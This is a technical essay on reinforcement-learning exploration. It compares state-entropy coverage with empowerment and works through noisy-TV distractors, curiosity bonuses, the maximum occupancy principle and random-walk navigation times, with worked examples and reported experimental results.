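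Real agents will usually have bits in several columns. If the request-taker obeys half the time and otherwise rolls the die, it enters the requested room in 17 cases out of 32. About 1.17 of its 4 bits come from choice and 2.83 from policy randomness. If instead it always presses the right button, but the floor throws it into a random room half the time, the choice term is still 1.17 bits and the other 2.83 come from environment noise. Empowerment is 4 bits in the first case, because the agent could stop rolling the die, but only 1.17 in the second.

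Kiefer discusses an objective that gives some of these sources separate weights. Under the maximum occupancy principle, an agent seeks to keep its future paths varied, and its score at each step is

αH(A|s) + βH(S′|s,A).

The first term is the entropy of the agent's actions, and the second is the noise in their results. With a positive β, the agent is drawn to the tumbler's floor. Kiefer notes that a negative β approximates empowerment, because the agent then keeps its actions varied and avoids unpredictable results. The approximation depends on different actions having different effects. With α = 1 and β = −1, a passenger who presses 16 buttons at random scores 4 bits per step, the same as the dice-roller, even if the buttons do nothing. Empowerment avoids this problem because it starts from the entropy of the outcomes, not of the actions.

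### When coverage and control agree

Coverage and control are equal if the dynamics are deterministic, the record compares outcomes from the same start at the same time step, and the agent's whole sequence of actions counts as its choice. With a fixed start s and a fixed step n, the time term is zero. Deterministic dynamics remove the noise term, and counting the actions as the choice puts policy randomness under choice as well. All that remains is

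H(Sₙ|S₀ = s) = I(A₁…Aₙ;Sₙ|S₀ = s),

so the entropy of the outcomes is the control that the agent exercised. If it reaches all possible states equally often, it has exercised all the control available from s.

Each condition matters. The eight-target agent of the previous section violates the first, since misses reduce its empowerment but not its outcome entropy. Entropy and empowerment can also differ when they are measured over different horizons. For the coin-tossing agent on the ring, visits over a long run have an entropy of 4 bits, but one-step empowerment is 1 bit. Its 15-step empowerment is 4 bits, because it can move on any number of times from 0 to 15 and so end in any of the 16 rooms.

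Human movement is an example where the remaining condition fails. *Skilled motor control implies a low entropy of states* (2021) examines people controlling a pendulum whose motion is deterministic. All the uncertainty therefore comes from the participants, but some of it is unintended, because they can't move exactly as they mean to. These errors make the pendulum's state vary, and state entropy alone does not separate this variability from the variability that the participants chose.

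Empowerment in continuous states needs a further assumption about resolution, because the ordinary definition gives an infinite value when there is no noise. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, replace that definition with the largest possible entropy of the next state, which equals the logarithm of the volume the agent can reach. This defines control as coverage, though of the states the agent could reach without a collision rather than those it has visited. They estimate the volume by simulating many possible trajectories from the current state, and multiply a navigation reward by the logarithm of this volume. In tests on 100 maps, a simulated drone trained with this reward succeeded in 89% to 99% of runs, depending on a safety setting, compared with 82% for the navigation reward alone. They did not compare their method with other methods for safe navigation.

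Garg and colleagues instead add noise, as Jung and colleagues did, and they add it to every action. Without the noise, their measure reaches its maximum whenever the skills' paths share no state after the start, even if the paths are very close together. Adding noise makes nearly identical paths overlap, so those skills count as nearly the same. The policy therefore needs some randomness before the measure of control is informative.

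### A bound that works in one direction

Even when the three conditions fail, coverage limits control. Let C be whatever counts as the agent's choice, either a sequence of actions or the label of a policy. For any way of choosing from state s,

I(C;Sₙ|S₀ = s) = H(Sₙ|S₀ = s) − H(Sₙ|C,S₀ = s) ≤ H(Sₙ|S₀ = s),

because the entropy of a discrete variable is never negative. This holds for every distribution over choices, including the one that achieves the capacity. Empowerment therefore cannot exceed the highest outcome entropy that any behaviour attains from the same state at the same horizon. If no behaviour can spread an agent over more than two states, for example, its empowerment is at most 1 bit.

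A single policy's coverage sets an upper limit on the control that this policy exercises, but not on what the agent could do with another policy. After 15 steps from a fixed room, the coin-tossing agent's position has an entropy of 3 bits, because it usually ends up about seven or eight rooms along. Its empowerment at that horizon is 4 bits, so treating 3 bits as the upper limit would understate the effective number of rooms by a factor of two.

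The bound also requires empowerment and state entropy to be measured at the same horizon. Suppose an agent waits in a lobby for 15 time points, and at the next one it can enter any of 16 other rooms. Its empowerment from the start is 4 bits at that horizon. In a record of all 16 time points, the agent is in the lobby 15/16 of the time, so the state entropy is at most 0.59 bits however the agent behaves. The bound applies to the entropy of the final room, which can be 4 bits. Low entropy in a pooled record is therefore not evidence that the agent lacks control at a particular moment.

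The bound is most useful for ruling out control. Showing that an agent has control also requires knowing how much of the outcome entropy remains when the choice is held fixed.

### Whether the dice-roller chooses its rooms

The split depends on what counts as the agent's choice. The table lists the dice-roller's 4 bits as policy randomness, but one could object that the agent itself rolled the die, and that the roll determined which button it pressed and so which room it entered. The chain rule holds for any variables, so it can't show which split is correct.

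As with the random walk in the previous section, the dice-roller exercises 4 bits of control if actions count as choices and none if only the goal counts. The action reading measures how much the agent's actions affect what happens, regardless of what produces them. It suits comparisons between states or robot bodies, where the agent's program is not yet fixed or is not of interest. The goal reading measures whether the thing that selects the behaviour also selects the outcome.

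The two readings differ on effective empowerment. The dice-roller's potential empowerment is 4 bits on both readings, provided that "press the button for room 7" is a permitted behaviour. *Variational Intrinsic Control* gives a reason to apply this condition strictly, because an option is useless to an agent that cannot learn it. If the dice-roller could never learn to do anything but roll, rolling would be the only permitted behaviour, and even its potential empowerment would be zero on the goal reading.

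Attributing the variety to goals leaves open where the goals come from. Skill-learning programs usually draw their labels at random during training. A request-taker that draws its own requests behaves like the dice-roller, except that it rolls a moment earlier. A label differs from an ordinary die roll because someone can set it. Suppose the dice-roller's die is a random-number program that produces the same roll whenever it starts from the same seed. If an operator can set the seed before each move, the seed works as a label, and the 4 bits come from the operator's choice instead of policy randomness. The operator still has to find out which seed leads to which room before the agent can take requests.

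Counting actions as choices also gives odd results when the agent reacts to what it sees. In another of Belikov's examples, a dealer draws cards at random and a robot records the colour of each card in a notebook. Unlike a prisoner in a locked room, the robot determines what the notebook contains. Its k actions share k bits with the final page, so it gets the maximum score for control even though it only copies the dealer. Belikov considers a different score that subtracts the part of each action that follows from what the robot saw. Under that score, copying scores zero, but the best strategy is to write random symbols. If goals are counted as the choices instead, neither robot exercises any control, while a robot that could write any requested page would exercise k bits.

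Another advantage of the goal reading is that the choice term doesn't change when randomness is reassigned between agent and environment. Kiefer argues that objectives like maximum occupancy presuppose a boundary between the two, and it isn't always obvious where to draw it. For example, the tremor in a person's hand could count as the person's own randomness or as noise in the equipment they are using. Reclassifying the tremor changes the last two terms of the split but not their sum, H(S|T,Z), so the choice term stays the same. If actions count as choices instead, the amount of control depends on whether the tremor is part of the action.

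To judge whether an agent can go to a state on request, we should count the goal, because a request can only work through something the requester can set. The action reading tests whether the agent's environment would let some policy reach that state.

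## Noisy televisions and other variety the environment supplies

The tumbler covers its 16 rooms evenly because the floor throws it around. To study variety that the environment supplies, exploration researchers usually use the *noisy TV*, typically a screen of static that the agent can't predict or control.

### Two ways to get stuck in front of a screen

The noisy TV first mattered as a trap for curious agents, which receive a bonus whenever they fail to predict what happens next. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) traces the problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on agents that build a model of their world, and the name to a 2018 paper by Yuri Burda and colleagues. As a curious agent sees more of a maze, its model of the maze improves, so its prediction errors and the bonus both shrink. Static on a television stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the bonus doesn't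 shrink and the agent keeps watching.

An agent that maximises state entropy makes no predictions, but it can also get stuck at a noisy television, because every new picture counts as a new state. This happens only when the number of different pictures is large. A coin that flips itself at every step, for example, would hold a curious agent but not a state-entropy agent. Suppose the curious agent's reward is its prediction error, log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it had assigned to what happened. The coin gives it 1 bit per step forever, while a fully learned maze gives it nothing, so it stays with the coin. For a state-entropy agent, the coin adds only two states, heads and tails, to a maze of perhaps 100 cells, so the best policy spends about 2% of its time at the coin.

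### How much time the television takes

Suppose the noise is the same everywhere, so that every cell of the maze has a TV and the picture doesn't depend on the cell. A state is now a pair of cell and picture, and

H(cell, picture) = H(cell) + H(picture).

The agent can't change the second term, so the best policy is the same as without the TVs. With 100 cells and 900 equally likely pictures, the maximum reported entropy still rises from 6.64 to 16.46 bits. In practice the noise may also affect behaviour, because an agent that estimates entropy from a limited sample now has 90,000 cell-picture pairs to sample instead of 100 cells.

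Now put a single TV in a room of its own, beside N ordinary cells where the agent can stay as long as it likes. At each step the TV shows one of K pictures, all equally likely. If the agent spends a share p of its time in the TV room and divides the rest evenly among the ordinary cells, its state entropy is

H = h(p) + p log₂ K + (1 − p) log₂ N,

where h(p) is the binary entropy used for the eight-target agent. At the maximum, the slope with respect to p is zero:

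log₂((1 − p)/p) + log₂ K − log₂ N = 0.

This gives p/(1 − p) = K/N, so p = K/(N + K). With 100 ordinary cells and 900 pictures, the agent spends 90% of its time in front of the TV, dividing its time evenly among all 1,000 states.

| Pictures, K (with N = 100) | Share of time in the TV room | Maximum state entropy | Empowerment over a long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6.66 bits | 6.66 bits |
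| 10 | 9% | 6.78 bits | 6.66 bits |
| 100 | 50% | 7.64 bits | 6.66 bits |
| 900 | 90% | 9.97 bits | 6.66 bits |
| 9,900 | 99% | 13.29 bits | 6.66 bits |

The last column assumes that the agent moves without error and has enough steps to reach any cell. It can then choose among 101 places, so its empowerment is log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 bits. The picture carries no further information about what the agent chose, so empowerment doesn't depend on K.

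If some pictures are more common than others, 2 raised to the entropy of the picture replaces K in the formula. A TV that shows the same picture 99% of the time therefore takes up hardly more time than an ordinary cell, even if it has 899 other pictures.

Changing the objective to the average of log d(s), as in the experiments by Hazan and colleagues, makes no difference, because the even distribution also maximises that average. The relative coverage used by Jin and colleagues does make a difference, because no policy can make a particular picture appear at a given step with a probability above 1/900. At a threshold of 1%, all the pictures are therefore insignificant. If the threshold were low enough to make them significant, the data would have to contain each picture only in proportion to that 1/900, which regular visits to the room provide.

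### A button that changes the picture

Suppose instead that the picture stays on the screen until the agent presses a button, which replaces it with one of the K pictures at random, possibly the same one. At each step the agent can press or not press, so the empowerment of this choice is at most 1 bit. It is lower in practice because a press sometimes brings back the old picture, and comes to 0.994 bits for 900 pictures and 0.32 bits for two. An agent that presses at every step gives the picture an entropy of log₂ K, or 9.81 bits for 900 pictures, but exercises no control because its choice never varies.

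With a fixed plan, a longer horizon adds nothing, because the picture is already random after one press and further presses leave it random. An agent that watches the screen can do better by pressing until a requested picture appears. For 900 pictures this takes 900 presses on average, and about 4,140 presses are enough to succeed 99% of the time. So the agent has reliable control over the picture within 5,000 steps, though not within five. This only works because the picture stays until the agent replaces it. If the TV changes by itself at every step, no strategy can make a requested picture appear at a given step more than one time in 900. (A TV with a channel selector is a different case, since there the agent picks the picture.)

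### A television in the maze

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, measured how a noisy TV affects coverage scores. They studied single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning (SGCRL), which gives the agent one goal state and no reward. The agent learns to represent each state as a list of numbers, so that states that tend to follow each other have similar representations. It then heads for states whose representations resemble the goal's. When it visits a region and doesn't find the goal there, the representations of those states become less similar to the goal's, so the agent goes elsewhere.

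They compared SGCRL with PPO+RND, a novelty-seeking agent that combines PPO, a common algorithm for training policies, with random network distillation (RND; Burda, 2018). In RND, one network learns to reproduce the output of another, which has fixed random weights, on the states the agent has visited. The agent gets a bonus in states where the learning network does badly, because those states are probably new. PPO+RND also received a reward for reaching the goal, weighted twice as heavily as the novelty bonus, so neither agent explored entirely without a task.

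The 11 by 11 maze had four rooms, with the start in the top-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. The TV was an extra state coordinate that took a random value between 0 and 11 at every step in the bottom-left room and was always 0 elsewhere. The researchers divided the space into grid cells, 121 without the TV and 371 with it, and recorded the fraction that each agent had visited after 300,000 steps, averaged over at least five runs.

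| | Coverage without the TV | Coverage with the TV | Success rate without the TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO+RND | 0.82 of 121 cells | 0.91 of 371 cells | 90% |
| SGCRL | 0.90 of 121 cells | 0.36 of 371 cells | 98% |

The sizes of the two grids fit a TV room with 25 floor positions and 11 noise levels at each position, since 96 + 25 × 11 = 371. If so, PPO+RND visited about 338 cells. At most 96 of these can lie outside the TV room, so at least 242 were combinations of a floor position and a random number. An agent that maximised state entropy on this grid would spend 275/371 of its time, or 74%, in the TV room if nothing restricted where it could stay.

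SGCRL may have seen the whole maze despite its low score of 0.36, because an agent that stood once on every floor position might score as little as 121/371, or 0.33. The score alone can't prove that SGCRL did so.

PPO+RND spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the TV room as SGCRL did, even after it had found the goal. The TV had a much smaller effect on success rates, lowering them by about 8% for SGCRL and 11% for PPO+RND, to roughly 90% and 80%. The reward for reaching the goal may have helped PPO+RND leave the screen, so the result is weak evidence about how an agent driven by novelty alone would behave.

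In a further test, Bastankhah and colleagues let the agent move freely along the extra coordinate. The start and the goal both had the value 0 on that coordinate, so the agent didn't need to move along it. PPO+RND covered 65% of the 1,331 cells and SGCRL about 40%. They count the lower figure as better here too, because they want an agent that ignores anything irrelevant to its goal. But the agent can reach these extra cells at will, and SGCRL neglected them as it neglected the random numbers in the TV test. Its low coverage in that test therefore doesn't show that it can distinguish noise from states under its control.

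### How the remedies work

Many remedies for the noisy TV distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains no matter how much data the agent collects. A curious agent that responds only to epistemic uncertainty should lose interest in static.

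One way to tell unfamiliar states from noise is to train several networks to predict the next state, each from different initial weights, and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. The networks disagree in unfamiliar states. In front of a noisy TV, a network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average of all the pictures, so after enough data the networks agree and the bonus disappears, even though every prediction is still wrong. Plan2Explore rewards this disagreement one step at a time. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) refines the method for agents that plan ahead in a learned model. Its reward, conditional information gain, subtracts the part of the disagreement that earlier steps of the same planned path already account for. An agent that plans to cross the same uncertain corridor twice is rewarded mainly for the first crossing.

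Aleatoric mapping agents (AMA) keep a single predictor but also use it to estimate how much the outcome varies. The bonus is the squared prediction error minus a multiple of the estimated variance. The two terms should cancel for the static once the network has learned how noisy the screen is.

Hou and colleagues reward improvement instead. Their method, learning progress monitoring or LPM, works as follows:

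1. A model predicts the next observation, and the program records the logarithm of its mean squared error.
2. A second network learns to predict what this log error was, on average, before the model's latest update.
3. The agent's bonus is the predicted old log error minus the actual new one.

If an update cuts the error on some transition from 0.4 to 0.1, the bonus is log 4. If the average error in front of the TV is 0.3 before and after the update, the bonus averages about zero. Assuming Gaussian noise and some technical conditions, Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is zero exactly when the model gains no information from the data, and that it is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the information gained. They call the bonus a monotone indicator of information gain, but this lower bound doesn't guarantee that a larger gain produces a larger bonus.

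The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) comes closest to a test for control. It trains an encoder so that a second network can infer the agent's action from the encoded observations before and after it. This training doesn't reward the encoder for keeping anything that doesn't help identify the action, such as the picture on a TV that runs by itself. The agent's bonus is its error in predicting the next encoding. This remedy fails if the agent can press a button to refresh the TV's picture. A new picture then reveals that the agent pressed the button, so the change helps identify the action. Because ICM encodes each observation separately, the second network can detect the change only if the encodings keep some information about which picture is on the screen. The next picture is unpredictable, so the bonus persists.

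### Tests with noise that the agent sets off

Joseph and colleagues built distractors that work like this button, so that the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears. In three tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds, the action "drop" gave the floor or a coloured orb a random new colour and did nothing useful. The agents received no reward from the environment, and the researchers counted the episodes in which an agent completed the task anyway. All the methods used the same learned world model and differed only in the bonus.

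One of them, active pre-training (APT), approximates a state-entropy objective by rewarding states that are far from their nearest neighbours in a batch. Without a distractor, APT succeeded about twice as often as CIG in ObstructedMaze, where the agent has to find hidden keys and move balls that block doors. With the distractor, APT, ICM, RND and two other methods fell to nearly zero successes in all three tasks. Only Plan2Explore and CIG still succeeded regularly.

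In ObstructedMaze with the distractor, APT still had the highest visit entropy of any method. Joseph and colleagues say its extra coverage went to distractor states. That explanation fits their measure poorly, because they calculated entropy over grid cells, and the colour of the floor doesn't change which cell the agent is in. APT was apparently still moving widely through the maze, but without doing what the task required with the keys and doors.

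The results in continuous control are less clear. In a maze for a four-legged robot, where one component of the robot's action could change the colours of the walls, RND, APT, ICM and an episodic novelty method stalled near their initial coverage. Three of them also levelled off early without the distractor, so only ICM's result is good evidence of a noisy-TV effect. Joseph and colleagues describe Plan2Explore as immune to the distractor by construction, but it also lost coverage in this maze. Its networks' predictions about noise converge only after they have learned the noise's average, and until then the distractor can still attract the agent.

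Hou and colleagues tested several of these remedies in MountainCar, a standard problem with a car in a valley. They added a component to the agent's action that, when positive, froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. For five of their seven methods, the table gives the share of 100 regions of the true state space that each method visited, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
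|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% |
| Action-predicting features (ICM) | 91% | 13% |
| Learning progress (LPM) | 77% | 67% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| Error minus estimated variance (AMA) | 33% | 13% |

The action-predicting features collapsed, as one would expect from the argument about the button. LPM lost the least, but its result with noise varied by about 15 percentage points between runs, so its lead over the ensemble is uncertain.

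They also counted how many of the 2,176 positions in a three-room 3D maze agents visited. LPM did best in both noisy conditions, reaching 1,434 positions with a wall of static in the middle room and 1,340 when standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from states already seen in the episode did best, with 1,276. LPM's average over the three conditions implies that it reached about 1,269 without noise, fewer than with it. Noise shouldn't help an agent explore, so part of these differences may be chance.

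Hou and colleagues treat high coverage as success because they count only the agent's true position, whereas Bastankhah and colleagues treat low coverage as success because they count the random number as part of the state. A coverage figure from a noisy environment is hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers counted the noise.

### A clock on the wall

Suppose a clock hangs in the maze. Its hand moves one place per step whatever the agent does, so the agent can learn to predict it but can't influence it. A lamp with a switch is both predictable and under the agent's control. The table shows how long the agent would receive a bonus for each object, with one-step empowerment for comparison.

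| Measure | Clock | TV that runs by itself | TV with a refresh button | Lamp with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | until learned | always | always | until learned |
| Ensemble disagreement, AMA or LPM | until learned | early in training | early in training | until learned |
| Prediction error in action-predicting features | little or none | little or none | always | until learned |
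| Empowerment | 0 bits | 0 bits | under 1 bit | 1 bit |

The methods in the second row treat the clock and the lamp alike, so they select for learnability. Hou and colleagues illustrated this with a small test on pairs of handwritten digits, in which a 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. No action affected what came next, but the methods still gave a bonus for these transitions at first. LPM's bonus for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 training steps, and AMA's after about 400.

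A simple clock will occupy the agent only briefly, but a complicated one might hold its attention for much longer. For example, an agent rewarded for learning progress could watch the movements of planets for as long as its predictions keep improving. Whether a pattern is learnable also depends on the learner. A program that generates pseudo-random pictures follows an exact rule, but a network that can't learn the rule will treat the pictures as noise.

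Action-predicting features distinguish the clock from the lamp, but only by correlation. If the agent habitually turns left when the clock shows twelve, the time helps to identify its action, so the encoder may keep the time. The same problem arose with Belikov's turning agent. Once the agent can predict the lamp, it gets no reward from the lamp under any of these bonuses, although it controls the lamp as fully as before.

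None of this is a fault in a method for gathering data. An agent that wants an accurate model of its world should study the clock and stop studying the lamp once it understands how the lamp works. A good model also helps the agent plan, so learning can lead to control. But high coverage from an agent that resists noise shows only that it didn't waste time on static. It could still have learned mostly about things it can't influence.

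### The case for valuing random transitions

Attraction to noise has so far counted as a failure, but it does not under the maximum occupancy principle, which the previous section introduced through Kiefer's discussion. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible. In their theory, food and other rewards matter only because an agent needs them to keep moving.

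They give several reasons for the principle. Animals and infants move and explore without any evident reward, and their behaviour varies even when one strategy would be enough. Reward functions are also often arbitrary. For example, designers could reward a cleaning robot for the weight of the dust it collects, the volume of the dust or the energy it saves. Under the principle, nobody has to choose a reward, and the agent needs no separate survival instinct, because a dead agent has no more paths to occupy.

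Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for measuring occupancy by entropy. They assume that visiting a path of probability p adds an amount C(p) to the agent's occupancy, and they require C to be smooth, to decrease as p grows, and to give path occupancies that add up over successive parts of a path. Entropy is the only measure that meets these requirements. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of their random results, so the plain logarithm would weight both equally, but the score given earlier weights the actions by α and their results by β.

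The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp[(βH(S′|s,a) + γV(s,a))/α],

where V(s,a) is the expected value of the next state and the entropy is in natural units. If α and β are equal and two actions promise the same future value, an action with two equally likely results gets twice the weight of an action with one certain result. With just these two actions, the agent takes the random one two thirds of the time, and each of the three possible results occurs one third of the time. If the agent has N ordinary actions and a button that brings up one of K new random pictures, it presses the button K/(N + K) of the time, the same share as in the TV room. A smaller β weakens the effect. With 900 pictures the button has 900 times the weight of an ordinary action when β equals α, but only about eight times when β is 0.3α.

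An agent doesn't necessarily seek out noise if it also takes its future into account. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms, each with a food source, where the agent used up energy at every step and died when it ran out. In one room, every action moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Agents with a larger β spent more time there. But they spent less time there as the discount factor γ rose, giving later steps more weight, because an agent in that room can't reliably get to food. With a positive β, the agent could be attracted to the room or avoid it, depending on γ.

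Experiments with a pole balanced on a moving cart had similar results. In the right half of the track, the agent's pushes sometimes failed. Agents with β = 0 avoided this half more as failures became more frequent. Increasing β made agents spend more time there and in some cases considerably reduced their life expectancy.

This reply works when noise endangers the agent, but not when a harmless TV sits next to a full larder. Pressing the button there doesn't reduce the agent's future value, so the formula gives that action the full extra weight. Greater foresight would even make the TV more attractive, since every later press adds to the value of staying. This is an objection to using the occupied paths to measure what the agent can bring about, though not necessarily to a theory of lively behaviour, which can include random variety in what the agent seeks.

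One of their experiments makes the preference for randomness look more attractive. An agent shares an arena with a pet that moves at random, and it can open or close a fence that confines the pet. The fence is open about half the time with β = 0 and almost always with β = 1. To the agent, the pet's movements are environment noise, and valuing that noise leads it to give the pet more freedom.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also criticise empowerment for producing little variety. In the grid world with food, their agent visited every location unless food was scarce. An agent that moved to the states with the highest five-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. This criticism applies to agents that only seek out high-empowerment states, not to agents that learn to use their options. The agent with wide coverage in the main grid-world test had β = 0, so it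 had no preference for environment noise. It covered the grid through policy randomness, combined with enough foresight to stay fed.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to agents that can't observe everything. The agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners, and it can see whether a source has food only when it is at that source. It therefore keeps a belief, the probability that each source is full, and chooses actions based on its position, energy and belief. The occupancy agent switched between the two sources. An empowerment agent mostly stayed near one source, as did an agent based on active inference, a theory in which agents seek preferred states and information. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set β to 0 in these simulations, so the agent again got no bonus for random transitions.

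With a positive β, their formula would reward the joint entropy of the next observable state and belief, which would exclude some kinds of noise. In their model, the agent's observations away from the food are coin tosses unrelated to whether a source is full, like a very small noisy TV. The outcome of a toss doesn't affect the agent's belief, so the tosses would earn no reward. An observation at a food source can change the belief, so it would earn some reward even though the agent doesn't control when the food returns. A TV picture would earn nothing if the modeller treats it as an uninformative observation, but up to log K if the modeller includes it in the observable state.

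## Random-walk policies and reaching a state on request

In the noisy-TV examples, the environment produced the variety in visited states. A policy can also produce this variety by acting at random, even in an environment without noise.

### A coin toss on a ring

Suppose 100 states form a ring. At each step, an agent can move one place clockwise, move one place anticlockwise or wait, and every action always succeeds. A policy that moves clockwise or anticlockwise with probability 1/2 each at every step is a *symmetric random walk*.

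Over a long run, the walk spends the same share of time in every state. If each state has a share of 1/100, it receives 1/200 from each of its two neighbours, which adds up to 1/100 again, so the shares don't change. The state entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, the highest any policy can reach. One of these bits comes from time, because a walk from a fixed start alternates between even-numbered and odd-numbered states. The other 5.64 come from the policy's randomness.

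Now suppose someone asks for a state k places away. Let t(k) be the average number of steps until the walk first reaches it. If we cut the ring at the target, we get a line with the target at both ends, at positions 0 and 100. Dartmouth College's *Lecture 23* (2014) uses the same cut to solve a ring of nine states. Since the walk makes one move and is then equally likely to be on either side,

t(k) = 1 + ½t(k − 1) + ½t(k + 1), with t(0) = t(100) = 0.

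Rearranging gives

t(k + 1) − t(k) = [t(k) − t(k − 1)] − 2,

so each increase is 2 smaller than the one before. If the first increase is d, all 100 increases add up to 100d − 2(0 + 1 + … + 99) = 100d − 9,900. This total must be zero because t is zero at both ends, so d = 99. Adding up the first k increases, 99 + 97 + 95 and so on, gives

t(k) = k(100 − k).

| Distance to the requested state | Random walk, average steps | Directed agent, steps |
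|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 |
| 10 | 900 | 10 |
| 25 | 1,875 | 25 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 50 |
| Average over all 100 targets | about 1,667 | 25 |

The random walk reaches a neighbouring state in one step half the time, but when its first step goes the other way it can wander for so long that the average is 99 steps. It does even worse against the directed agent when there is a deadline. If both agents have 100 steps to reach the opposite state, the directed agent needs only 50, and the random walk succeeds less than once in a million attempts.

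The ring itself is fully controllable. An agent can reach any of the 100 states within 50 steps, so the potential empowerment at that horizon is 6.64 bits. Replacing the coin flip with the rule "take the shorter way round" is enough to give the agent full control. A different policy would not have helped the tumbler from the 16 rooms, because the floor determined where it went.

Visit shares alone are not enough to tell which of the two policies produced them. Hazan and colleagues cite a standard result that for any policy, even one that uses its history, there is a stationary policy with exactly the same visitation distribution. In each state, the stationary policy picks each action as often as the original policy does there. Suppose an agent on the ring receives a stream of requests for random states and always takes the shorter way round, choosing at random when the two ways are equally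 long. By symmetry, it leaves every state clockwise and anticlockwise equally often, so the stationary policy that matches its visits is the random walk. Any objective that depends only on visit shares, as all those in their paper do, therefore gives this agent and the random walk the same score.

The random walk is still a good way to collect data here, because it soon tries both moves from every state. A planner could use the log of those moves to find the shortest route to any target, but the control would then come from the planner's policy rather than the random walk.

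### A combination lock

In other environments, random actions rarely take an agent far from where it starts. Suppose an agent starts at the bottom of a chain and has to advance 20 times to reach the top. In each state, one of two actions advances the agent and the other sends it back to the bottom. The advancing action varies from state to state, as on a combination lock. At the top, the advancing action keeps the agent there.

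An agent that acts at random makes 20 correct choices in a row with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. Most attempts fail within a step or two, so it takes about 2.1 million steps on average to reach the top for the first time. Over the long term, it spends half its time at the bottom, a quarter one place up, an eighth two places up, and so on, which gives a state entropy of about 2 bits. An agent that repeatedly climbs to the top and resets visits all 21 states equally often, which gives an entropy of log₂ 21, or 4.39 bits.

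If an agent in this environment reaches the top in 9,000 of 10,000 attempts, luck is not a credible explanation, since random actions would produce about 0.01 successes. To succeed that often, the agent must pick the right action about 99.5% of the time in each state. An agent that is right 90% of the time reaches the top in only 12% of its attempts. A single visit during a run of several million steps is much weaker evidence of control, since a random agent would probably have got there too.

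### Comparing with random actions

Coverage is therefore evidence of control only to the extent that it exceeds what random actions achieve in the same environment, from the same starting states and over the same number of steps. On the ring, random actions give a long-run entropy of 6.64 bits, so the same score from a trained agent is no evidence of control. On the lock, they give only 2 bits, so they don't account for a score of 4.39. The comparison also guards against coverage inflated by noise, because noise such as television static raises the random agent's score too.

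The number of steps matters because a slow baseline eventually visits as many states as a faster agent. In 50 steps, the random walk on the ring visits about 11 different states on average, while an agent that keeps going one way visits 51. The average time the walk takes to visit the whole ring follows from the product of distances found above. When the walk reaches its jth new state, the visited states form an unbroken stretch with the walk at one end. The next new state is one step away in one direction and j steps away in the other, so reaching a new state takes 1 × j steps on average. Adding up j from 1 to 99 gives 4,950 steps, compared with 99 for the agent that keeps going one way. The two agents' coverage would differ after 50 or 500 steps but would look the same after 50,000.

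Researchers also have to choose which random policies to compare an agent with. If the same action advances everywhere on the chain, instead of varying from state to state, an agent that picks one action at random at the start of each episode and repeats it will reach the top in half of its episodes without having learned anything. A baseline that draws a fresh action at every step would reach the top in only about one episode in a million, so the comparison would wrongly suggest that the agent had learned something. A fair comparison should therefore include random policies that repeat their actions, as well as the agent's own program before training.

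Covering states faster than the random-walk baseline does not show that an agent can go to a requested state. The agent that always goes clockwise covers the whole ring 50 times faster than the random walk, but it goes clockwise whichever state is requested. Testing for this ability requires requesting specific states and checking whether the agent goes to them.

### Reaching a state within L steps

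Lim and Auer (2012), in *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs*, proposed judging reward-free agents by whether they learn to navigate, and by how much exploration this takes them. (An MDP is a Markov decision process.) Gajane, Auer and Ortner, in *Autonomous Exploration for Navigating in MDPs Using Blackbox RL Algorithms*, restate the definitions. The agent starts in a fixed state s₀, and in every state it has a reset action that takes it back there. For a policy π, the navigation time τ(s) is the expected number of steps before the agent first reaches s. A state belongs to the set S_L if some policy reaches it with

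τ(s) ≤ L.

Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs*, call such a state *L-controllable*. They avoid "reachable" because it often means only that some policy has a non-zero chance of ever getting there.

S_L is a property of the environment. An agent controls only the states in S_L for which it has a suitable policy and knows which one to use. On the ring, S_L contains 51 states when L = 25 and all 100 when L = 50. If an agent's only policy is the coin toss, the only state it reaches within an average of 50 steps is the one it starts in. It can reach 23 states within an average of 1,000 steps each, and all 100 only when L is raised to 2,500.

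When L is large, a policy can satisfy the definition while ignoring the request. The agent that always goes clockwise passes through every state within 99 steps, so at L = 99 it satisfies the definition for every state in the ring. The definition counts the first arrival and doesn't require the agent to stop there. It therefore tests whether the agent can steer toward a requested state only if L is close to the length of the shortest route.

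The definition uses an average, while reliable control, as defined earlier, means a high probability within a stated number of steps. With a reset action, each implies the other up to a modest factor. If the average arrival time is L, the agent arrives within 2L steps at least half the time, since otherwise the average would be higher. If it resets after 2L steps without success and tries again, it fails four times in a row with a probability of at most 1/16. It therefore arrives within 8L + 3 steps at least 94% of the time. In the other direction, suppose an agent succeeds within n steps with probability 1 − e and resets whenever it fails. Its average arrival time is then at most

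(n + e)/(1 − e).

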